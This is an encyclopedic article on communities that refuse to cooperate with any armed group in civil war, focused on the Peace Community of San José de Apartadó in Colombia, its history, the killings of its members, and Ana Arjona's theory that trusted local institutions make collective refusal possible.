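# Civilian autonomy: communities that refuse to cooperate with any armed actor

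## What it means to refuse every armed actor

Civilian autonomy, in the study of civil war, is a community's ability to run its own affairs and stay out of the fighting while armed groups are present. Most people in a war zone have little of it. They feed the fighters who come to the door, answer their questions, pay what the local commander asks, or leave. In a small number of places, unarmed villagers have told guerrillas, paramilitaries and government soldiers that they will not give any of them information, food, recruits or other help. These villagers cannot stop a patrol from entering, yet some of their communities have kept up their refusal for decades.

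*Civilian Resistance to Rebel Governance* (Arjona, 2014) describes how one community in Medio Atrato, in the Colombian department of Chocó, refused to cooperate with any armed actor. When the FARC, then the country's strongest guerrilla army, settled in the area, the community council went to the commander and explained the community's statutes. Under these statutes, the community was neutral and had its own rules for settling disputes. No armed actor, including the national army, could enter the houses or the school, and fighters could not have romances with local women. The FARC accepted these terms, and the arrangement lasted until other armed groups arrived.

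### Refusal and its neighbors

An *armed actor* is any organization that uses force in a conflict, including rebels, paramilitaries, criminal groups, and the state's army and police. Including the state matters because citizens ordinarily owe their government taxes, testimony and sometimes military service, so a village that turns soldiers away may well be refusing a legal obligation.

Cooperation is behavior that benefits an armed actor. Masullo (2015), in *The Power of Staying Put*, follows Arjona in dividing it into obedience, where civilians carry out an order, and support, where they help without one. Noncooperation is the refusal of both, and Masullo (2020), in *Civilian Contention in Civil War*, adds that the refusal can be direct or indirect. Civilians can easily help indirectly, as when a shopkeeper sells rice to a fighter's cousin, knowing the fighter will eat it. Masullo's definition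 covers disguised refusal, villages that declare their land off limits, and communities that raise militias. Armed communities have their own problems, such as finding weapons and learning to use them, but noncooperation is most puzzling where people have no weapons at all.

Several other responses to war resemble noncooperation. People who flee withhold their help from the armed groups, but they give up their land and their community. People who withdraw into their homes and avoid public life may want no part in the war, but they set no limits on what a commander can ask of them, and they usually comply when he asks. Others disobey in secret, as when a merchant finds a reason to shut his store when a fighter comes to buy. Such acts are common wherever armed groups rule, but most are small, individual and deniable. Fence-sitting is nearly the opposite of noncooperation, because fence-sitters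 help both sides at once.

Civilians may also side with the rival of the group that controls their area, even when the rival is weaker. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, calls this defection, meaning active collaboration with the rival, and observes that armed groups often mistake mere noncompliance for defection. A farmer who will not talk to the army may be neutral or may be protecting guerrillas, and soldiers cannot tell which. This partly explains why many refusing communities make their position public and apply the same rules to everyone.

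*Civilian self-protection* is a broader term for anything civilians do to avoid or reduce violence against them. It only partly overlaps with noncooperation, because people often protect themselves by cooperating, for instance by paying a guerrilla tax on time. Autonomy is different again, since a community can pay that tax and still run its own school and settle its own disputes. Researchers have used these words loosely, along with "voice," "resilience" and "resistance." In *Refusing to Cooperate with Armed Groups*, Masullo (2021) argued that the spread of near-synonyms was hindering research and proposed noncooperation as the root concept because it names the act itself.

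Jose and Medie (2018), in *Civilian Self-Protection*, divide self-protection into non-engagement, nonviolent engagement and violent engagement. They take their examples from Sweida, a mainly Druze area of Syria. Its residents had practiced non-engagement by staying out of the civil war and keeping their sons from enrolling in the army, to avoid provoking revenge attacks. Jose and Medie think this may be one reason the area had been fairly calm. On July 25, 2018, the Islamic State attacked Sweida and killed more than 200 people in twelve hours. No government troops were there to help, and local youths and militiamen turned to violent engagement, fighting back with what weapons they had. The Medio Atrato council's talk with the FARC commander is an example of nonviolent engagement, because the villagers dealt with the armed group directly and unarmed.

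Peace communities do not fit neatly into one of these categories. Jose and Medie count neutrality as non-engagement. Krause, Masullo and Paddon Rhoads, in *Civilian protective agency*, treat declaring an area off limits to armed groups as a form of resistance and class flight separately, as evasion. The second view seems closer to what happens in practice, because a village that wants armed men to respect its neutrality generally has to go and tell them so.

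None of these strategies is reliably safe. Jose and Medie report that violent engagement tends to have a worse record than the other two. Their earlier article, *Understanding Why and How Civilians Resort to Self-Protection in Armed Conflict* (2015), discusses cases in which self-protection contributes to attacks on civilians. Krause and colleagues point out that open refusal carries the same danger.

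### Why refusal is surprising

Scholars of civil war generally expect civilians to collaborate with whoever controls the place where they live. Kalyvas hypothesized that the more control an armed actor has over an area, the more collaboration it will get there.

He argues that in such wars each side depends on local people to identify the enemy, because guerrillas and both sides' spies hide among civilians. A group that patrols an area day and night can find and punish those who inform for its rival. It can also protect its own helpers from the rival's reprisals. As the war drags on, land, goods and favors run short, survival comes to outweigh political sympathy, and collaboration depends more on credible threats. If the army then drives the guerrillas out and stays, villagers who preferred the guerrillas will start collaborating with the army. Their preferences may eventually shift too.

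Kalyvas supports this with cases from several centuries. In the Ille-et-Vilaine, in western France, village allegiances in the 1790s followed the local military balance more closely than the views people had expressed before the war. When counterrevolutionary rebels took over the countryside, the neutral villages and many that had been staunchly republican went over to them. In Hiep Hoa, in South Vietnam, a farmer might attend a rally of the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas, at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local Vietcong could report that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted. Kalyvas calls this part of the evidence anecdotal, but its breadth makes the general tendency hard to dispute.

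The theory does not assume that civilians care who wins. Kalyvas cites an estimate that only about 5 percent of a population actively supports either side, and he describes most ordinary people as having weak preferences and a strong wish to survive. Wanting to be left alone is therefore normal in a civil war, but it is rare for a whole village to act on that wish together and openly.

Armed groups have reasons to resist civilian neutrality. According to Kalyvas, they want the exclusive help of everyone in an area, and they prefer a little exclusive help to a population that stays neutral or hedges. At a minimum, they expect civilians not to betray them to the enemy. A neutral village can promise this to every side, which may be why neutrality can be negotiated at all. But the promise helps some sides more than others. In Vietnam, silence hurt the government, because it needed information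 to find the guerrillas, while the guerrillas mostly needed people to keep quiet. An army in that position has some reason to see neutrality as help for the other side.

Small favors to an armed group can also lead to deeper involvement. Kalyvas retells the story of a Nicaraguan peasant who wanted nothing to do with the war but met contra rebels in the forest by chance and gave them food. Without really deciding to, he became their courier. Two years later, under pressure from both the contras and state security, he was a full-time fighter. Cases like this suggest why a community might forbid giving armed groups even a meal, though the rule seems harsh.

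Even if everyone in a village would prefer to help no armed group, the villagers face a collective action problem, in which all of them would gain by acting together but each does better by leaving the effort to the others. If a hundred households agree to refuse and the armed groups come to treat the village as neutral, all hundred are safer, including any that quietly went on selling information. But the households that refuse openly are the ones in danger. Each household therefore has a reason to let its neighbors go first, and if enough of them wait, nobody refuses. Arjona calls collective resistance to an armed group's rule a classic problem of this kind, since nobody can reserve the benefits for those who took part.

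Refusing an armed group becomes less dangerous for each person as more people join. A commander can kill one defiant farmer with few consequences, but if he kills most of a village, he loses its future help, damages his group's standing elsewhere and may provoke a strong response from the state. The first people to refuse therefore face the most danger, and it is vital that villagers believe their neighbors will keep refusing.

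Refusing every armed actor requires nearly everyone in a community to take part, whereas a strike can succeed with nine workers in ten. Kalyvas explains that the damage an informer does has little to do with how many other informers there are, which is why the Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet that the government controlled. By the same logic, if two households report to the army, the guerrillas may stop seeing a hundred others as neutral. Near-unanimity is hard to achieve because people are frightened and can't easily check on one another.

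Theories of collective action have standard answers to such problems, such as rewards that go only to those who take part. Poor villages have few rewards to offer, and Masullo finds that the conventional explanations do not convincingly explain why resisting communities emerge. In *Migrate, Cooperate, or Resist*, Moreno León (2022) studied civilian protests in Colombia between 1988 and 2010 and tied people's ability to mobilize to what they stood to lose by migrating or supporting one side instead. Refusal is dangerous, but so are the alternatives, and for some villagers the difference in danger is smaller than an outsider would guess.

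### The armed actors of the Colombian war

Most of the evidence on noncooperation comes from Colombia, where several armed groups have fought over the same rural areas for decades. The war began in the 1960s, when peasant self-defense groups left over from an earlier civil war, La Violencia, formed the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla movement that aimed to take power. The National Liberation Army (ELN), a smaller guerrilla group formed in the same decade, kept fighting after the FARC made peace.

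The guerrillas funded their growth through drugs, kidnapping and extortion. Regional and local elites, who felt threatened by the guerrillas and by the prospect of a peace deal with them, formed right-wing paramilitary groups. These groups spread across the country and brought intense violence between the 1980s and the 2000s. The army failed to combat them and, Arjona writes, often cooperated with them. Villages trying to stay neutral could therefore find it hard to treat soldiers and paramilitaries as separate parties.

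Many paramilitaries demobilized between 2002 and 2006, but successor groups soon took over parts of their territory and their trade. The most powerful of these is the Gulf Clan, which lives largely off drug trafficking and extortion and calls itself the Gaitanist Army of Colombia (EGC). The 2016 peace agreement between the government and the FARC set up a court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), to investigate and judge the gravest crimes of the war, including those of soldiers. Some FARC units rejected the agreement or later took up arms again.

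Rural Colombians elect village councils called *Juntas de Acción Comunal*, which organize local works such as roads and often settle disputes between neighbors. The councils existed before many of the armed groups arrived, and a commander who wants to govern a village has to work through them, push them aside or tolerate them.

### From peace zones to explanations

Communities in the Philippines began to declare "zones of peace" in the late 1980s. Villagers on the southern island of Mindanao refused to cooperate with either the New People's Army, a communist guerrilla force, or state troops, and their zones drew attention abroad. In Colombia, peasants in La India, on the Carare River, started an association in 1987 that reached agreements with the armed groups around it. The Peace Community of San José de Apartadó followed in 1997. Masullo also cites accounts of nonviolent civilian responses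 to armed groups in Mozambique, Uganda, Afghanistan, Bosnia and Rwanda, so the practice is not limited to one country or one kind of war.

Activists, aid workers and some scholars described many of these cases, but for a long time little else was written about them. Researchers in related fields largely overlooked small villages that tried to keep armed groups out. Those who studied civil war concentrated on violence and on the people who joined or helped armed groups. Specialists in social movements worked mainly on Western democracies, and specialists in nonviolent resistance on large campaigns to topple governments or end occupations.

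In 2014, Arjona wrote that nobody yet knew how common civilian opposition to rebels was, or why it emerged in some places and not others. Descriptions of villages that refused could not show what set them apart from villages that did not. Answering these questions requires comparing communities, including ones that never organized. Arjona drew a random sample of Colombian municipalities to make such comparisons, and Masullo built a database of the country's noncooperation campaigns.

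Masullo's doctoral thesis, *A theory of civilian noncooperation with armed groups* (2017), an example of the newer work, argues that the desire to refuse is likely to grow where territory is changing hands, where violence against civilians has recently jumped, and where people have come to feel that they will be targets whatever they do. This is consistent with Kalyvas's account. If collaboration brings safety only when the group that receives it is in firm control, it brings much less in a village that two armies are fighting over, so refusal is less dangerous by comparison. Very intrusive rule by a single group can also provoke resistance, even where territory is not contested. To refuse, people must not only want to but also be able to act together under threat, and scholars disagree mainly about where that ability comes from and when an armed group will tolerate its use.

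## The Peace Community of San José de Apartadó

San José de Apartadó is a rural district of 32 hamlets in the hills of Urabá, a banana-growing region of northwestern Colombia. On March 23, 1997, several hundred of its farmers declared themselves neutral in the war and founded a peace community, a settlement whose members publicly promise not to help any armed actor and live by rules that enforce the promise. According to the community, armed groups had murdered 326 of its members by 2017. The community still exists on much the same land, and its members still refuse to help guerrillas, paramilitaries, soldiers or police.

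### Urabá before 1997

San José was a young village, and its founder, Bartolomé Cataño, was still alive in 1996. Many settlers had moved to Urabá in the 1950s and 1960s, some to work on the banana plantations and others to flee La Violencia. Masullo reports that the region's population grew from about 15,700 in 1951 to 77,000 in 1964. The state did little to regulate this growth. Plantation owners and ranchers clashed with unions, squatters and small farmers, and the guerrillas who appeared at the end of the 1960s won considerable support.

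The Abibe Mountains, where many of the hamlets lie, offer armed groups a refuge and a route for smuggling weapons and drugs. The FARC governed San José through the 1980s and into the 1990s. It built roads, supplied goods and gave protection, and many residents obeyed it, worked with it or joined it. Villagers who spoke to Masullo remembered those years as fairly peaceful. This history probably helps explain why soldiers and paramilitaries kept treating the farmers as guerrilla supporters after they had declared themselves neutral.

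Paramilitaries pushed into the area in the mid-1990s, with the army's help or at least its tolerance. On February 28, 1996, they killed several residents at a roadblock at the village entrance. In June alone, 811 people abandoned 27 settlements in the district. Unidentified gunmen killed Cataño on August 16. On August 29, soldiers killed a farmer, Alberto Yepes, in front of his wife and children and passed off his body as a guerrilla's. On September 16, paramilitaries dragged four local leaders from their houses and killed them in front of their neighbors.

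The FARC also became more dangerous as it lost ground, killing farmers it suspected of informing. By the end of 1996, helping either side could get a person killed, and neither could protect the people who helped it.

### Why people stayed

The villagers first demanded protection from the state. In 1996, about 800 of them marched to the city of Apartadó and camped in its coliseum. After they negotiated with a government commission and went home, several of the march's leaders were murdered. Around 1,500 people began looking for a way to stay in the district without joining either side.

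Many of the people who stayed had little choice. Most families with savings or somewhere to go had already left. Those who remained lived off their plots and expected to go hungry in a city, and some had lost everything in earlier displacements and would not start again. Staying was also partly an act of defiance. In certain hamlets paramilitaries had given everyone five days to leave, and residents recalled that the killing began after three days. The families gathered in the center of San José, which was nearly deserted by then, because they could still walk to their fields from there.

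The Catholic Church and its allies helped the farmers turn their wish to stay into a plan. A proposal by the bishop of Apartadó, Isaías Duarte Cancino, inspired the declaration of neutrality. The Inter-Church Commission for Justice and Peace, a human rights group from Bogotá, sent the organizer Eduard Lancheros and the Jesuit priest Javier Giraldo. The Jesuit research center CINEP, the Dutch branch of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi and the mayor of Apartadó also supported the farmers. One community leader told Masullo that villagers already had the idea of refusing cooperation before any of these people arrived, but the villagers made the Commission's constant presence a condition of going ahead.

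Soldiers in the village did not allow private meetings, so the farmers met in the church and the health center, where they thought armed men were less likely to intrude. Leaders and advisers often talked among themselves first and then told everyone else their conclusions. The process was therefore not fully equal, though anyone could speak before the villagers ratified the declaration.

Lancheros told the farmers at every meeting that they must never take up a weapon. Masullo thinks the farmers stayed unarmed more out of prudence than doctrine. They could not have outfought any of the armed groups, and no one would have believed they were neutral if they had been armed.

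Álvaro Uribe, then governor of Antioquia and later president, wanted neutral zones where people would cooperate with the army but not with the illegal groups. The farmers banned the army and police along with the other armed groups. This was the logical choice for people who had watched soldiers kill their neighbors, but it put them in open conflict with the government from the first day.

### Rules, work and discipline

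*Conmemoración masacre San José de Apartadó*, by the Unidad para las Víctimas, the state agency for victims of the war, puts the number of founders at 500. Only civilian farmers aged twelve or older may join the community, and members may leave when they like. They promise not to carry weapons, give armed groups supplies or take part in the war in any other way. They also promise to do collective work and to oppose injustice and impunity. They may not sell or drink alcohol within the community, or ask an armed group to settle a dispute, because taking a quarrel to a commander means accepting him as a judge.

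Under these promises, according to Masullo, the community's small shops do not sell to anyone who carries a gun or whom the shopkeepers know to belong to an armed group, including soldiers and police. Members also do not grow coca or work as day laborers for landowners with ties to armed groups. People who want to join attend workshops on the community's history and rules, then live as members for up to three months to see whether they can manage it.

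Members elect an Internal Council every year, which manages the land they hold in common. When Masullo did his fieldwork, the council met every Wednesday, sometimes all day, to discuss new dangers, offers of outside money and requests from visitors. On Thursdays everyone did community work, such as clearing trails between hamlets or tending and sorting cacao for export. Separate committees handled health, education and other matters. After violence drove away the state's teachers and the education ministry refused to send new ones, the community set up its own school.

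Work groups grow food collectively, which matters for safety as well as income. Armed groups have repeatedly blocked the road and stopped food from reaching San José. At times they let through only vehicles belonging to the diocese and to Peace Brigades International (PBI), which sends unarmed foreign volunteers to accompany people under threat. Without its own crops, the community would probably have had to bargain with whoever held the roadblock.

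The council also enforces the rules, without any armed force to back it up. Its strongest sanction seems to be the loss of membership. The clearest cases involve money that the state offers to relatives of murdered people, which the community regards as payment for tolerating impunity. Some members had to leave because they accepted the money, and others left so that they could accept it. The rule is hard on poor families, but people who cannot keep the rules can leave instead of breaking them in secret, which would endanger everyone else.

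Signs and fences mark the community's land, and no armed person may enter it. But its members live among neighbors who never joined. In 2014 the community was present in at least 11 of the district's 32 hamlets, and according to the Unidad, the district has 2,665 inhabitants. Neighbors can sell to soldiers or attend a paramilitary meeting without breaking any promise, and some of the community's worst recent disputes have been with these neighbors.

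The community bans cooperation with armed actors and the agencies responsible for public order, but members deal with public bodies that have no security role. They have pursued cases in court and asked an Ombudsman's representative to go with them to meet people occupying their land. Some leaders also stay away from elections.

### The killings

Armed groups responded to the declaration within five days with an incursion that lasted weeks and killed several members, including important leaders. Giraldo counted 47 dead in the first nine months, nearly one in ten if the founders numbered about 500.

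Most of the killers were paramilitaries and soldiers, but the FARC, the armed group villagers knew best, killed members too. On October 6, 1997, it murdered Fernando Espinosa, Fernando Aguirre and Ramiro Correa, who sat on the Internal Council. The date and names come from the community's own testimony in *Threats and Controls Dressed Up as Peace Dialogs* (2026). According to this statement, the three men gave their lives opposing collaboration with armed actors.

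On July 8, 2000, about twenty hooded men entered the hamlet of La Unión and accused the villagers of helping the guerrillas. They separated the women, children and old people from the rest and shot six men dead. PBI-Canada's *PBI-Colombia accompanies the Peace Community of San José de Apartadó alongside dhColombia* (2026) reprints an account from 2000 in which human rights groups said that troops of the army's 17th Brigade were nearby and that a helicopter, probably the brigade's, was overhead.

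The most notorious attack came on February 21, 2005, in the hamlets of Mulatos and La Resbalosa. Soldiers and paramilitaries killed Luis Eduardo Guerra, a leader of the community, with his wife, Bellanira Areiza, and his 11-year-old son, Deiner. They also killed Alfonso Bolívar, his wife, Sandra Muñoz, and their children Natalia and Santiago, who were 5 and 2. The community lists an eighth victim, Alejandro, whom Unidad para las Víctimas does not name in its account. According to the agency, paramilitary commanders said the small children would become a guerrilla threat if they lived.

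The 17th Brigade's soldiers were in the area on a mission called Phoenix, whose declared purpose was to protect the people of San José, according to *The Government Makes Peace with the Peace Community* (Cote, 2025). A court acquitted ten soldiers, but prosecutors and the community appealed, and a higher court held a lieutenant and two second lieutenants responsible as co-perpetrators of the killings. A former captain who admitted taking part was also convicted, as were 20 paramilitaries. Human rights organizations have asked prosecutors to investigate three generals and two colonels for planning the operation.

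The government then decided to put a police station in the center of San José. The community saw this as a breach of its neutrality and a danger, because guerrillas might attack the police. Its members left their houses and moved to nearby farmland at La Holandita, also known as San Josecito. They had to leave behind a memorial of more than 150 painted river stones, each with the name of a dead person, and Masullo reports that the military destroyed it. On March 20, 2005, a month after the massacre, Uribe, by then president, said that residents were accusing some of the community's leaders and defenders of helping the FARC. He also said that the community was obstructing justice and restricting people's freedom.

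On March 19, 2024, gunmen killed Nalleli Sepúlveda and Edinson David in the hamlet of La Esperanza. The community blames paramilitaries. Press reports quoted by PBI-Canada are a little more cautious. One attributed the shooting to a criminal group that had apparently threatened the community, and another noted that the Gulf Clan was the main armed group in the region. One newspaper described the victims as a woman and a child, while President Gustavo Petro later called them a young couple. Six days before her death, Sepúlveda had painted a message against mining on a gate that the community had rebuilt after someone destroyed it.

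### How many people have died

Published totals for the community's dead range from 47 to 326, and much of the difference comes from the dates they cover. Masullo gathers counts from Giraldo, CINEP, Amnesty International and PBI, and describes how members carried a coffin covered with names through Apartadó in March 2014. PBI-Canada gives the community's 2017 figure. Sur's *Presidente Petro admitió que el acto de perdón a comunidad de paz* reports what Petro said in June 2025.

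| Who counted | Period | Total | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraldo | First nine months | 47 | Members killed |
| CINEP | 1997 to October 2005 | 150 | Reported homicides, 130 of them attributed to paramilitaries and the army |
| Amnesty International | First ten years | At least 170 | Members killed or disappeared |
| PBI | First 15 years | 210 | Assassinations |
| Names on the coffin | Up to March 2014 | More than 260 | People the community had lost to the war |
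| The community | Up to 2017 | 326 | Members murdered |
| Petro | From 1997 to 2025 | More than 300 | Killings; he also spoke of 300 "direct victims" |

The total rises by 116 between PBI's 2012 figure and the community's 2017 figure. New murders seem unlikely to account for the whole increase. The later totals may include neighbors, relatives or people who died before the community was founded, since the description of the names on the coffin is broad enough to cover them. Petro's figure is close to the community's and may repeat it, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

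Amnesty's count is more clearly defined, but it covers only the first decade and combines deaths with disappearances. The state's register of victims cannot settle the question because it records events by municipality. It lists 96,540 people for Apartadó as a whole, most of whom had to flee their homes. CINEP's data are fairly clear on who was responsible, with paramilitaries and the army accounting for about 87 percent of the killings it recorded.

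### The apology and the tribunal's order

In December 2024, the government and the community signed a friendly settlement of a case before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The state accepted international responsibility for multiple violations and made specific commitments, as Bonilla Mora (2025) reports in *Historic*. One commitment concerned titles to land the community had acquired, and another led to a new commission that will review failed criminal investigations. There was reason to doubt that the new commission would achieve much, because according to PBI-Canada's *PBI-Colombia accompanies the Peace Community of San José de Apartadó* (2025), nobody had carried out the orders that the Constitutional Court issued in 2007, and a similar commission created in 2012 had produced no concrete results.

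At the presidential palace on June 5, 2025, Petro delivered the state's public apology for violations between 1997 and 2007. He said that soldiers had directly killed most of the people murdered in San José and asked why the courts had not investigated. Sur reports that he also called the ceremony "somewhat hypocritical" because the heads of the army, Congress and the courts were absent. He thought an apology from the president alone was not an apology from the state. Giraldo, who had accompanied the community since its founding, still thought the event was important. But he warned that paramilitaries had become a de facto government in parts of the country and that the central government did not know how to confront them.

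Five weeks later, on July 11, the community received new death threats against its legal representative, Germán Graciano Posso, and other members of the Internal Council.

The JEP, the court created by the peace agreement, has a separate case on the war in Urabá. In 2024, it recognized 90 people from the Peace Community of San José de Apartadó as victims in that case. Its Order 09 of November 28, 2025, dealt with the responsibility of former FARC members for crimes in the region, and the community objected to one paragraph. As the community quotes it, the paragraph states that the FARC's 5th Front killed two community members at the end of 1997 after accusing them of assaulting farmers outside the community. A former commander acknowledged responsibility.

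The community answered that the FARC had killed three people and that the accusation was a lie, because nobody had ever forced neighbors to join. The Unidad also lists three people whom guerrillas killed in the hamlet of La Linda in 1997. This may be the same crime, though the agency gives no month and groups it with events before the founding. The quoted passage presents the accusation as the killers' stated motive, not as something the court accepted as true. The community's objection is still understandable, because the order records the killers' reason for the murders and the victims can no longer answer it.

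The community's position on reparations has become harder to interpret. The Unidad reports that on February 10, 2026, the community applied for recognition as a group with a right to collective reparation. A month later, the community repeated that it had never accepted victims' reparations, because its dead were not merchandise. These positions are compatible if the community objects to money for individual deaths but accepts collective measures such as land titles, as it did in the 2024 settlement.

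### Threats during the peace talks

The government began formal talks in Qatar with the Gulf Clan, or EGC, in September 2025. The record of what happened in San José during the talks comes almost entirely from the community's own testimony. Its members saw some of the events themselves and heard about others from neighbors.

According to a secondhand report from the Peace Community of San José de Apartadó, a paramilitary commander told residents of Mulatos in late October 2025 that his men would already have killed members of the community if the talks had not been under way. He threatened José Roviro López, a member of the Internal Council, and others. At another meeting that month, paramilitaries said that the community must leave La Unión and that they would treat anyone who defended it as a military target. In November a farmer who owned part of a property called El Palmar fled the area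 after receiving threats.

Over the next months the EGC increased its control over everyone in the district. In January 2026 neighbors told the community that paramilitaries had banned farmers from slaughtering, buying or selling cattle, and in some cases required both parties to register a sale. In February commanders summoned residents to compulsory meetings and imposed fines. Community members saw paramilitaries lead loaded mules across the community's farm at La Resbalosa, which has a memorial to the victims of 2005. On March 9, police officers entered San Josecito, saying they wanted to stop farmers from trading there, and refused to leave when members told them uniformed officers were not allowed in.

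The dispute over El Palmar shows that neighbors can also threaten a peace community. On October 11, 2025, a group that included two brothers from La Unión occupied part of the property. The community accuses one of the brothers of being a paramilitary. The other said on local radio that the community was using documents to push his side off the land and obtain title from a judge. The community replied in *Death Threats* (2025) that it had bought its share legally and that nobody had filed an objection to its application for title.

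Other residents had asked the government for bodyguards, claiming that the community had threatened to kill them. Some also said its members were listening in on paramilitary radio traffic. The community denied both charges, and no independent finding supports either. The radio rumor was more dangerous because armed groups kill people they take for informers.

### Under the new government

Abelardo de la Espriella won the presidential election of June 21, 2026, and took office in August. His government ended peace talks and stepped up military action, according to Justice for Colombia's *Colombia human rights update September 2026* (2026). If the commander in Mulatos meant what residents heard him say, the talks had been restraining his men, and that restraint is now gone. In August the new president also announced that nobody was authorized to communicate with armed groups, which Indepaz,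 a Colombian peace institute, criticized. Officials could in principle use such a ban against farmers who tell paramilitaries to leave their land.

The EGC remained strong in the area. On July 31, its members threatened four journalists in the city of Apartadó, as the Committee to Protect Journalists reported in *4 local journalists threatened by Colombia's largest drug-trafficking group* (2026). That month, the community took part in a three-day "peasant university" with other rural movements, where participants discussed sugarcane, land law and ways of resisting, as PBI-Canada describes in *PBI-Colombia accompanies Peace Community of San José de Apartadó at Universidad Campesina*. PBI volunteers also joined community members at a commemoration of the dead of La Unión. More than two years after the murders of Sepúlveda and David, the community was still demanding justice.

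### Survival or failure

The founders mainly wanted to stay on their land, and by that standard the community has done well. Paramilitaries ordered people out of these hamlets in the 1990s, and almost thirty years later farmers who refused to help them still live and work there. Members spent the first months in the village center, then organized groups to return to hamlets they had abandoned. The community now has a school, a cacao business and a working council. It also got the state, which had long treated its members as suspects, to admit responsibility.

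But the founders also hoped that armed groups would respect their neutrality, and this has not happened. In *En San José de Apartadó la historia empieza a repetirse*, Sur notes that members admit they were wrong to expect it. Even the lower death tolls are terrible for a settlement that began with about 500 people. A parent who looked at these numbers could reasonably conclude that leaving would have been better. Community leaders told Masullo that each attack made them stronger, but they had survived and stayed, and families who left may see it differently.

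The death toll in San José cannot show whether refusing to cooperate with armed groups reduced or increased the danger. These groups were already killing people there before anyone declared neutrality, and those who fled faced poverty and the loss of their farms. Measuring the effect of refusal would require comparing San José with similar villages that obeyed the armed groups.

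## The view that trusted local institutions make refusal possible

Many farmers in San José obeyed the FARC for years before they refused to help it, while other Colombian villages limited the group's control from early on. Ana Arjona, a political scientist, thinks the difference depends mainly on the rules a village already had when the armed group arrived. Where people considered those rules legitimate and followed them, they could credibly threaten to resist together, and commanders often left them alone in most matters to avoid a fight.

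### What an armed group wants from a village

In *Rebelocracy* (2016), Arjona assumes that rebels and paramilitaries want to control territory and gain the benefits it brings, such as money, recruits and contacts. Clear rules help them do this. Villagers who know what a commander will punish are more likely to obey him, and some will help him without being asked. His men can also keep a closer watch on people who are supposed to follow a known routine.

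These rules bind the fighters too. A commander who forbids his men to steal cattle gives up meat now in return for cooperation later, which makes sense only if he expects to still be there. Arjona calls this expectation the group's time horizon. It shortens when the group is fighting a rival for the same ground or when its own men ignore orders, and it may also shorten during some peace negotiations. A group with a short time horizon will not commit to any limits, and civilians cannot tell what might get them killed, a situation Arjona calls disorder.

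An armed group that plans for the long term strikes a bargain with the village, usually unspoken, in which each side has duties to the other. In the broad version, *rebelocracy* (the rule of rebels, though Arjona also applies the word to paramilitaries), the group handles security and taxes and also regulates such things as trade, politics, family quarrels and dress. In the narrow version, *aliocracy* (from the Latin for "other"), the group keeps order, collects food or money and forbids people to help its enemies, but leaves everything else to whoever was already in charge, such as a mayor, a village council or a priest.

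An armed group that can choose will prefer rebelocracy because it gains more that way. Running the local court is especially useful because people who bring their disputes to a commander get used to treating him as the authority.

Broad rule is hard for an armed group to maintain if people resist it, so the group has to estimate how a village would respond. Arjona argues that it settles for aliocracy, a more limited form of rule, where it expects organized resistance. In her account, this expectation gives villagers bargaining power, so they may never have to actually resist.

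### How institutions affect the response

Arjona defines institutions as the formal and informal rules that govern how people in a community deal with one another. They may come from the state, a church, an ethnic tradition, a farmers' association or a charismatic leader. High-quality institutions are both legitimate, meaning most people think them rightful, and effective, meaning most people obey them. A village that is fond of its old customs but no longer follows them has low-quality institutions. So does a village where one ethnic group successfully imposes its rules on another, because many people living under those rules reject them.

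Good local institutions make people want to resist armed groups. Someone who trusts the village council to settle a boundary dispute fairly has something to lose when a commander takes over the job. Villagers may welcome the commander if nobody settles disputes, or if the people who do are corrupt. Arjona reports that armed groups in Colombia often won considerable support in settlements of recent migrants and mobile workers, where they provided authority that had been missing.

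Trusted local institutions also make people able to resist. Neighbors who have run a cooperative or a council together know who keeps promises, have a way of reaching decisions and can put pressure on anyone who leaves the work to others. A village needs these things to overcome the collective action problem of defying an armed group. A divided village may hate its rulers just as much and still fail to agree on what to do.

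Even a well-organized village will not resist everything, because resistance takes time and money and may get people killed. Arjona expects people to accept a tax and a few security rules, which leave most of their way of life intact, and to organize only when an armed group tries to control the rest of it.

She distinguishes two kinds of resistance. *Partial resistance* opposes particular acts or rules of an armed group, as a protest might oppose a government's health policy. *Full resistance* opposes the group's rule altogether, as a protest might demand that the president resign. She makes the following predictions for places that a single armed group controls.

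| Local institutions before the group arrived | Group seeks limited rule (aliocracy) | Group seeks broad rule (rebelocracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Partial resistance | Partial resistance |
| High quality | Partial resistance | Full resistance |

Partial resistance appears in every cell because no armed group can watch everyone all the time, and because every group needs some help that it can't get by force and so has an interest in letting people complain within limits. Full resistance appears only where an armed group tries to impose broad rule on a community with good institutions. Since commanders learn to avoid this, open full resistance should be rare even if the theory is right.

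### Safety in numbers

Full resistance nearly always has to be collective. Suppose, for example, that a commander will kill at most four people in a village, because the political damage from another death would outweigh what he gains from it. Anyone who refuses alone is almost certain to die, and so are four people who refuse together. If 400 people refuse and the commander picks his victims at random, each faces a 1% risk of being killed. If 300 then back down, the risk for the remaining 100 rises to 4%.

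The example is simpler than most real situations. Commanders look for organizers, and if the commander in the example can identify ten leaders and kills four, each leader's risk is 40% while everyone else is fairly safe. Each armed group also has its own limit, so a village with three hostile groups around it could lose twelve people. The count may also restart the following year. If the armed groups around San José had a limit, it was far higher than four.

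Some evidence supports the assumption that the risk of political damage restrains armed groups. Research summarized in Peace Science Digest found that normative, political and security concerns influenced armed actors' responses to peace communities more than economic concerns did. Arjona points to a 2002 FARC attack in Chocó that killed 119 civilians. It drew enormous attention in Colombia and abroad, and the unit responsible publicly lamented the attack. But this kind of political damage comes after the killing, so it protects people only if the commander anticipates it.

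### Evidence from across Colombia

To test the theory, Arjona needed to know how villages had been run before and during the war, which hardly anyone had written down. For *Wartime Institutions* (Arjona 2014), her team selected municipalities where an armed group had been present in the past four decades, leaving out five thinly populated departments in the Amazon. In each municipality, they surveyed local informants about how far armed groups had intervened, used the answers to sort the communities, and chose two to four of them at random.

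The researchers held a workshop in every community. The participants almost always included a teacher, a local leader, a merchant and an elderly person. The group first drew up a timeline of events to aid memory, then worked out how local rules had changed over the years. Afterward the researchers interviewed each person separately. The dataset covers 71 communities and 11 armed groups, with 1,328 entries, each for one armed group in one community in one year. Other publications from the same project use different numbers of communities, from 38 in the analysis of resistance to 74 in the book, so their percentages do not all describe the same set of communities.

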